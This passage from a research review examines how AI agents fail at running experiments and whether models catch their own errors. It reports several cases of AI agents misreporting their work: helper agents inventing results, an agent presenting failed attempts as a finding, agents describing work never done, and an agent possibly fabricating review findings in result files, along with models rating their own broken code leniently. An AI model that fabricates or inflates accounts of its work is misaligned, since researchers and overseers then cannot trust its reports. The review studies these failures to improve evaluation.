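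When the code omits a needed condition, the experiment has no suitable comparison. One FIRE-Bench task comes from a study of racial bias in GPT-3.5's medical predictions. The original researchers removed all signs of race from the patient records, then added a chosen race back in, so that nothing else in a record could suggest a different race. According to Wang and colleagues, every agent in every run failed to reproduce this control and added race labels without a proper baseline. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent that parsed only 182 of its 500 replies wrote in its report that it had removed racial cues first, though only its code could show whether it did.

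Finally, a fallback can hide a failed call. Programmers often have code substitute a default value when a request to an outside service fails, so that one bad connection doesn't stop a long run. If the default is an empty reply, the scoring code marks it wrong, and an overloaded server's failure is counted as the model's error. If the default is made-up data, the results are meaningless. The monitor in EXP-Bench checks for a similar problem. When it finds placeholder data in a run, it searches the log for a possible cause, such as a runtime error that the agent may have been working around.

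### Nineteen discoveries under review

The experiments in *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) had no known answer, unlike most benchmark tasks. The system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed ideas based on 57 papers about agents and virtual environments. A human picked 50 and could add a few sentences of advice to each. The system then turned each idea into a plan and made five separate attempts to code and run it, 250 in all.

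After every run, the model read its own code, output and logs, and decided whether the experiment had finished successfully and followed the plan. If not, it changed the code and ran it again, up to 25 times. An average attempt took about 16 rounds and a little over two hours, cost $4.23, and produced about 500 lines of code. The same plan often led to different programs, so the system made five attempts and compared their results.

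It returned 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers judged the written reports as they would conference papers, and Jansen and colleagues then examined the code and tried to replicate the results. Six of the 19 were judged at least minimally sound and somewhat new. The other 13 did not necessarily have faulty code, since a correct result could still fail for lack of novelty. But the system's reports could differ greatly from what its code did, and a reviewer who reads only the report may miss this. The model did its own check before the report was written, so it evidently missed some of these differences.

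The human advice also seems to have helped, since about a third fewer discoveries met the same standard in a comparison without it. One piece of advice was to have a model judge the answers instead of matching text exactly, which prevents some of the scoring faults described above.

### The study that lost its experimental condition

A plan can also fail when little code is involved. In 2025, the organisers of the AI Village, a project that gives several models a computer each and a shared group chat, asked the models to design, run and write up an experiment on human participants. The group included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes what they did in 30 hours spread over two weeks.

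The models planned a study of how far people trust recommendations from an AI. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 began planning sessions in nonexistent rooms. Tekofsky considers the design good but far out of reach for agents without bodies or a budget. The design may also have been weaker than it looked, because 126 people across 90 conditions is 1.4 per condition, unless each person takes part in many of them.

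The organisers then worried that the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they could not provide, so they suggested a design without these. When the agents scaled down their plan, they merged the recruitment form with the experiment. Opus 4.1 wrote an online survey that included a question about how people felt about the last digit of their birth year. Sonnet 3.7 recruited most of the 39 participants. The survey had no experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare their answers with.

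The organisers prompted the redesign, so this is not a clean test of whether agents can carry out their own plan. Still, they did not ask the agents to drop the comparison. The form worked and collected responses, so no technical failure drew attention to the missing comparison. The agents had even run a pilot, in which Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini filled in the survey themselves. Opus 4.1 tried to calculate statistics from the three responses and decided that the sample was biased, because all the participants were young and had preferred not to state their gender. Gemini described the experiment's errors thoroughly, but only in its final report.

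## Is implementation really the weaker half?

In August 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) reported nearly the reverse of what EXP-Bench had found a year earlier. The agents it tested handled the engineering but failed at the research. The team, led from Princeton University, gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

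The two questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate computing budget, and full web access.

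The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

### Good engineering, weak experiments

Broken code didn't cause the low scores. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. When a missing system directory kept crashing four rented machines, the agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite, but never to repair an experiment. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

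The agents also caught some of their own errors. A repeat of the detector experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, noticed each time.

Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but problems arose when the agents tested them. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal, and its results did not hold when it tried ten traits. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a higher count might mean only that the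 model had picked up the vocabulary.

The agent tried six approaches to the detector question and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly using data it had artificially altered. It then presented the failures as a finding that TabPFN's internal workings offer no advantage for detecting the problem. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent's alternative detector, which ignored the internal workings, scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

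The agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent and to outside AI review tools, and the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. In its final review of the personality paper, it called the traits hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", which is close to what the human reviewer wrote. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. This is a fairly clear case of detecting problems without fixing them. However, the reviews listed serious faults among many small ones, and because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate.

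### A second model, and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one at scale. It improved on the earlier run by finding and using a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed no new method. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu describes similar habits in agents running on older models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5. Those agents did fairly well on code-driven tasks but were impatient and managed their resources poorly.

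The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the problems, though it covers only one question. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports the view that a harness with stricter controls would solve some of the problems. That is plausible for missed deadlines and ignored page limits, but less so for the choice of data.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The standard was also high, because the original authors had worked for much longer than six days. No human researcher attempted the questions under the agents' conditions. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed one of them to present its failures as a finding.

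These biases could easily move a score by a point, but they don't account for the five hand-picked traits or the artificial data, which the agents' own reviewers also criticised. The diagnosis is based on the agents' logs as well as the two scores. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanies the paper.

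### Three meanings of implementation

Much of the conflict with the earlier benchmarks arises because "implementation" covers three abilities: writing code that runs, writing code that tests the stated hypothesis, and judging whether that test is sufficient.

The comparison of prompts A and B can fail in each of these ways. The script can crash. It can also run but misread B's replies, in which case it no longer tests which prompt is better. Even if the extractor works and the script compares the right things, with only 400 questions per prompt it will miss B's small lead roughly nine times in ten. An agent that then reports "the prompts are equally good" has made no coding error, but it has made the same kind of mistake as in the detector paper.

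In the shadow evaluations, agents were good at getting code to run but poor at judging whether a test was sufficient. The evaluations provide much less evidence about whether the code tested the stated hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed all the code the agents had saved to their project, but they describe this review as a search for hidden or misrepresented results, not an audit for silent errors.

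There are some hints of implementation trouble in the detector paper. It gave different rules for raising the alarm in its main text and its appendix, so the reviewer couldn't tell which one had produced the results. The agent had also written its own version of a competing method, although the original code was public, and the reviewer asked for evidence that the copy worked as well. A weak copy would make the new method look better by comparison, and no crash would reveal the problem.

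In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers at 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. These scores also don't settle whether implementation is the weaker half, because the reviewers had the finished papers and web search but not the code, where a silent error would be.

### Where each study finds the weakness

The strongest recent evidence that implementation is still a bottleneck comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved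 none.

This alone could mean that the agents lacked good ideas. But newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the human paper in training and showed signs of remembering it, and they still fell short. So did Fable 5 when it received the paper's text. Fable 5.1 started to implement the published method and gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method is known to work, either the code was faulty or the experiments were a poor test of it, and the agent apparently didn't work out which. (Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may explain part of its poor result.)

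Other studies find a different main weakness. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine frontier agents wrote follow-ups to papers by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues did not find such false reports in their study's final papers. The instruction to double-check the helpers' work may explain some of the difference.

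In political science, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) similarly found that agents checked numbers well but had few new ideas.

| Study | Models | Where the agents mainly failed |
|---|---|---|
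| Kon and colleagues | Early 2025 or before | Leaving out required parts; code that did not run |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earlier | Code that crashed, or ran but gave wrong numbers |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 | Using a method that did not answer the question |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Judging whether a test was sufficient |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and successors | Finding a method that works, and reproducing a known one |
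| Welleck | Nine frontier agents, October 2026 | Reporting only what the records support |
| Hall and Myers | Newest models, November 2026 | Choosing the question |

In the newer studies, crashes and missing parts are no longer the main problem. Better models are probably one reason, but the tasks have changed too. EXP-Bench and the study by Kim and colleagues gave agents an outline or a nearly complete program and compared the result with a published experiment, which exposes coding faults. The shadow evaluations left almost every decision to the agents, so there were more chances for poor judgement to show.

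Agents are still not uniformly strong at engineering. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing software that runs trained models), according to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Whether implementation is the weaker half therefore depends on what counts as implementation. If it means getting code to run, the claim was reasonable for the models of early 2025 but looks wrong for the agents in the shadow evaluations. If it also includes choosing enough of the right data and knowing when a negative result is convincing, the claim still holds, though many researchers would call those tasks part of design. These studies don't reliably measure how often the strongest models write code that runs but tests the wrong thing.

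### How often do people make the same errors?

A high error rate in agents' experiments would matter less if human researchers did no better. Researchers often publish code that doesn't run. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, ran more than 9,000 files of code written in R, a language for statistics, that researchers had published alongside their data between 2010 and 2020. On the first run, 74% of the files crashed, and 56% still crashed after an automatic clean-up of common problems.

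In EXP-Bench, the best agent's code failed to run at a similar rate, in about two-thirds of the tasks, but for different reasons. Some of the R files were up to ten years old and had presumably worked on the computers where they were written, whereas the agents' code was new.

People do better when somebody fixes the superficial problems first. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026), teams re-examined 110 articles from leading journals. They repaired file paths and installed missing software before judging the code, and could then reproduce the published results 85% of the time.

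The same project provides the best figure for how often people write code that runs but is wrong. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, including duplicated observations, mislabelled treatment groups, and statistical models that differed from the ones in the article. Most of these are silent errors, though not all changed the conclusions. When teams rewrote 23 of the analyses in different software, they found major differences in the results of three and slight differences in ten.

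Brodeur considers 25% an underestimate, because the teams will have missed some errors and only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code used to clean it. The sample was also favourable, since all the journals required authors to share data and code, and most had an editor who checked what was shared.

The closest human figure for whether a test is sufficient is how well the results held up under other reasonable choices of analysis. Of the originally significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The share fell to 45% when the teams changed how they measured the outcome, although that figure is based on only 96 estimates.

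Other human error rates are harder to use. *Best Practices in Statistical Computing* (2021) cites an analysis in which 18.9% of 423 retraction notices mentioned errors in code or data, but that analysis covers only retracted papers. It also cites a finding that about one in five genetics papers contained errors because Excel had turned gene names into dates, which is a true silent error but a very specific one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, but an AI checker found them by reading the papers, and most were in formulas and text.

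The 25% of human studies with coding errors isn't directly comparable to the 84% of agent papers that failed Welleck's integrity check, because the first figure counts mistakes in code and the second mostly counts claims that the records don't support. The human studies had also been through months of work, peer review and often a check by a data editor, whereas the agents' papers were first submissions. The teams in Brodeur's project spent an average of 13 working days on each article, far more than most agent-written code receives.

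A fair comparison would give people and agents the same plan and have the same auditors check both sets of code without knowing who wrote which. None of these studies did that. They do show that silent errors are common in careful human work, so an agent that makes them isn't necessarily worse than a person.

People are also more likely to miss coding errors that produce the results they expect. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025), participants in a programming task were almost 20% more likely to detect a coding error when it produced an unexpected result. The errors left in published research therefore probably favour what the researchers already believed.

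## Why would a model miss in its own work what it catches elsewhere?

Many language models correct a wrong statement in a user's message but leave the same statement uncorrected in their own answer.

Suppose an agent wrote the faulty answer extractor in the comparison of prompts A and B, then reviews its work and finds nothing wrong. It may not know enough to see the fault. It may know enough but never start checking, or it may check and judge its own code too leniently. Or a long history of steps that depend on the extractor may anchor it to the assumption that the extractor works. The remedy depends on the cause, since missing knowledge calls for a better model, while a one-word prompt might be enough to make a model use knowledge it already has.

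Early studies of self-correction were mostly discouraging. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes became less accurate after reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no case of models successfully correcting themselves through prompting alone, except in tasks unusually suited to self-correction. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could correct a reasoning error once told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

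These results leave open whether a model that passes over its own error is unable to see it or never tried.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these two possibilities by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Each test uses a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In one version, the user's message contains both. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui places the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had generated it. The model continues from there and can either correct the error or stop. If it corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

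The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with one mistake planted in each solution, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that models had really made. A test counts as a success if the model reaches the right final answer. Tsui then calculates the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

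A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. On the word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 32.8%. The blind spot was larger, at 57.2%, on trivial questions such as 1 + 1, even though the model can answer them. Its accuracy on these was 99.7% when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own.

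Tsui's main results come from 14 open non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out a long chain of working. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often they reached the right answer in each version, including a third in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
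| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate where the error is or what the right answer would be, so the models must already have known how to correct most of these errors. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right one. Results also varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%.

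The gap may also arise because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas the model may simply stop after an answer that already looks complete. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Chen, Su and colleagues partly answer this objection by ending every version of their experiment with the same instruction to audit the reasoning so far. They planted a wrong claim in the model's earlier reasoning, then in some versions repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these copies made the model significantly more likely to name the claim and reject it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of doing so rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

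Repetition alone doesn't explain this. With Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Warning the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

These gains overstate the effect in ordinary use, because every task was chosen as one where the model had already let the error pass. There were also only 30 tasks per combination. Final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 models. On school-level problems, they gave the right answer but left the planted error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in under 6%. An uncorrected error does no harm in a maths problem if the final answer is right, but in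 an experiment the wrong value may already be in a file that the next script reads.

### Where the habit comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In five public collections of such examples, the typical answer contains no correction marker, meaning a word or phrase such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". The people who write these answers usually hand in a polished version, not their false starts. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 markers. (Those texts are also much longer, which accounts for part of the difference.)

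To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a habit of checking rather than more maths. However, some of the reduction came from a drop in accuracy after a user's error, from 65.2% to 55.6%, because the formula also counts that as a smaller blind spot.

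A second test changed the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as the model processes it. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each error, both when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's, and calculated the average difference between the two. Tsui then subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn, which made the activations more like those for a user's error. This technique, known as steering, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 1.9%.

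This is good evidence that the speaker's role affects whether the model corrects an error, at least in the two small models that Tsui steered. But the role doesn't account for the whole gap, since stronger steering brought Llama only to 31.4%, less than half its accuracy on users' errors. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### Errors that the models made themselves

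A planted error is usually a slip in something the model can do. Tsui also collected errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source. Llama 3.1 8B had recovered from 65.2% of the planted errors in word problems, but it corrected 9.9% of its own errors in one collection of maths solutions. Removing the hardest problems raised that to 12.4%.

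The models evidently knew enough to catch that small share of errors, so it is a minimum for how many they missed despite having the knowledge. The rest, about nine errors in ten, may reflect missing knowledge. This is plausible because a model tends to make errors where it misunderstands something, and the same misunderstanding then makes the error look right. The coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* also misread a task the same way in run after run.

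A stronger model may be no better at catching its own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. Presumably stronger models make fewer errors because they avoid the easy ones, and the errors that remain are harder to see.

### Do models go easy on their own code?

Leniency has been easier to measure in code than in most other work, because tests can show whether the code is right. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for reported problems in real software projects and rate how correct each patch was. The model rated the patch in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch. The projects' tests then showed which patches worked.

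They compared the formats using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 with a follow-up question, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. GPT-5 therefore misordered about one pair in a hundred in a new conversation and about one in nine in the same reply. Ratings were higher than in the new conversation mainly for broken patches.

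Missing knowledge can't explain that drop, since GPT-5 told the patches apart almost perfectly in a new conversation. The low figures for small models' own errors are consistent with this, because GPT-5 is far more capable and because rating a patch low requires only some suspicion that it is wrong, while correcting it requires finding out why.

The bias was much weaker when the patch came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation made them look like its own. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch also had little effect.

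Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found little sign that models recognise their own code and favour it. They showed five models single solutions to short Python problems and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did not identify any of the 1,668 solutions it saw as its own.

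When the models had to pick out their own code from two solutions, they relied mostly on style. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions are shorter, but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, whose solutions are usually longer. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one.

Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments and type labels and gave the variables neutral names. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, and Claude Haiku's preference for its own code over DeepSeek's disappeared. Yet a simple program trained to tell authors apart still identified GPT-5's stripped code at least 93% of the time, so the code contained signs of its author that the models didn't use when asked.

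The two studies are compatible if the leniency depends mostly on where the code appears. In a new conversation, a model can hardly tell that the code is its own, so it has little basis for favouring it. *Cross-Context Review* relies on a similar idea when it hands finished work to a new session. It is unclear why another model's patch doesn't get the same leniency when it appears in the same place. Models may respond to some familiarity with their own output that they cannot report, or the difference may only show in patches longer than the 7 to 20 lines that Barkhordar and Thapa's main models typically wrote.

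Labels can matter more when there is no right answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story elements on a 7-point scale. Without labels, the models did not favour their own sets once the analysis allowed for quality and how harshly each model judged. On average, they rated sets labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled "another language model", whichever model had actually made the selection. All ten judges showed the effect. Deciding whether an experiment is large enough or a baseline fair enough also takes some judgement, so this kind of leniency could plausibly affect an agent's view of its own design more than its view of its code.

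### What a long history does

An agent's history grows with every command it runs and includes the agent's earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such a history with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words, each with a number, and in every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

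To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the history with versions in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Larger models were just as vulnerable to these errors, but models that reasoned before each answer were not.

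This shows that earlier errors lead to new ones, which is not quite the same as failing to notice the earlier ones. Chen, Su and colleagues tested something closer to anchoring. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside.

A long history may also harm some abilities more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting extra text disrupted a model's running count across many steps far more than its work within each step. An agent with this weakness could process every file correctly and still lose track of which conditions it had run.

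### Newer models and longer experiments

Reasoning models do much better on the short tests. In Tsui's benchmark, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own turn than from the same errors elsewhere. After errors in their own turn, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% and its reasoning counterpart R1 averaged 90.8%. Adding "Wait" brought DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2%, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model starts checking.

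| Effect | Newest models behind the result | Result in those models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the model's own turn go uncorrected (Tsui) | Reasoning models of 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 | Small or absent |
| Models reject a claim more openly when it comes from outside (Chen, Su and colleagues) | Reasoning models gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek R1 | Significant only in Qwen3-30B; R1 already caught every error |
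| Models overrate their own broken code (Khullar and colleagues) | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Still present |
| Earlier errors lead to new ones (Sinha and colleagues) | Reasoning models of 2025 | Absent |
| The label "your own" raises scores (Chae and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Present in all ten judges |

Only the last of these results comes from frontier models of 2026. Leniency towards broken code has persisted since reasoning models arrived, and allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more did not consistently reduce a similar bias in its ratings of harmful code.

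*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-6 Astra, on a task closer to research. The model had to choose the best of four designs for software that runs language models, with help from a simulator that predicts how each design would perform. The researchers had altered the simulator's code. In half of the 58 problems, the alteration made it recommend the wrong design, and in the other half it changed the predictions but left the recommendation correct. After each choice, the researchers asked the model to review its decision.

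Over 174 attempts, the review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and introduce 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did best, and they gained from the review mainly by returning to sound recommendations they had first rejected.

The study also points to a simpler reason for missing a fault, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol often hadn't looked at the faulty code before choosing. It opened the altered code in only 4% of its first turns, but in 80% of conversations once the review was included. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna to read this code at the outset made them identify the flaw much more often, but didn't consistently improve their choices. The review also gave the models more computation and a hint that something might be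 wrong, so it doesn't measure self-correction alone. Measuring the blind spot would require presenting the model's choice as someone else's, which no version of the study did.

Catching errors becomes more valuable as the work gets longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. As Sinha and colleagues show, this chance falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy. If the model immediately noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99.5%, and the chance would fall to one half after about 138 steps.

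However, an error in an experiment is often harder to find than one in a short problem, where the model is shown the wrong line. An agent that never opens B's replies will miss the extractor fault no matter who wrote the code.

An agent may be less prone to this blind spot than the models in these tests, because when it reopens a script, the harness returns the text as a tool's output, not as part of the model's own turn. The evidence that this helps is uneven. In the experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues, presenting a wrong claim as a tool's output raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of open correction by 26.7 points on logic puzzles but only 3.3 on maths, and they did not test code.

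## Does a reviewer in a fresh session find more errors?

If models overlook errors in their own turn that they would correct elsewhere, one remedy is to have a new session that hasn't seen the conversation review the finished work. Song Tae-Eun tested this in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a function that counts working days skip Sundays but not Saturdays, so it ran normally but returned numbers that were too high.

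The same model then reviewed all 30 pieces under four conditions, three times each. Two conditions kept the original session, and two started a new one. A program compared each finding with the planted errors by line number and keywords. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1, which FIRE-Bench also uses, combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the averages in the corrected version of the paper, which calculates F1 for each piece before averaging.

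| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the finished work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session without the request | Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

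A second review in the same session did significantly worse than a review in a fresh session given only the work (p = 0.004, adjusted for multiple comparisons). The fresh review scored only 1.5 points higher than a single self-review in the original session, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.26), and its recall was slightly lower. A fresh session therefore seems better for a second review, but the experiment doesn't establish that it beats a single self-review in the original session.

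A difference in language complicates even the clearer result. The model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the new ones, but the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some correct findings in the English reviews. The program also counted findings of real but unplanted errors as false, so the true precision may be higher in all four conditions.

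The fresh reviewer did somewhat better without the original request, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). But a reviewer with only the experiment's code couldn't know that the script had left out a control condition the plan required, though it could still notice that the extractor misreads some of B's replies.

### How the first result fell apart

The fresh review ranked first only in the first run, although the first version of the paper reported that it beat all three alternatives, with the same ranking in every run. Its F1 was 37.2% in the first run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Song had tested only the first run for significance.

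Song found a more serious problem when reusing the records for a later study. Song had planned to call the model directly but ran out of credits and switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this setup, the session that launched the reviewers also wrote the files that recorded their findings, and Song had no copy of the reviewers' own output. For the third run of self-reviews, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song could not tell whether the agent had pasted real findings into the script or made them up, and excluded the run.

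Excluding that run changed the conclusion. Its F1 was 19.4%, well below the other two self-review runs (25.7% and 28.6%). With it included, the fresh review's lead over a single self-review is significant (p = 0.043). If the agent did make up the findings, the error was silent, because the files had the right format, the analysis ran to the end, and the result was the one Song expected. The remaining runs also lack the original output, so they are unverified too.

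Fresh sessions had already reviewed the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. Another found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. The first version still contained the false claim about the ranking, as well as figures attributed to Tsui's study of the blind spot that are not in that study. Nobody could have found the problem with the third run by reading the draft, because the evidence was in the script and the result files.

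*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports another fault found in the same audit. Fourteen review sessions with other models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the scoring had counted them as reviews that found no errors. The same thing happens when the fallback records an overloaded server's failure as a model's wrong answer.

### What repeated reviews add

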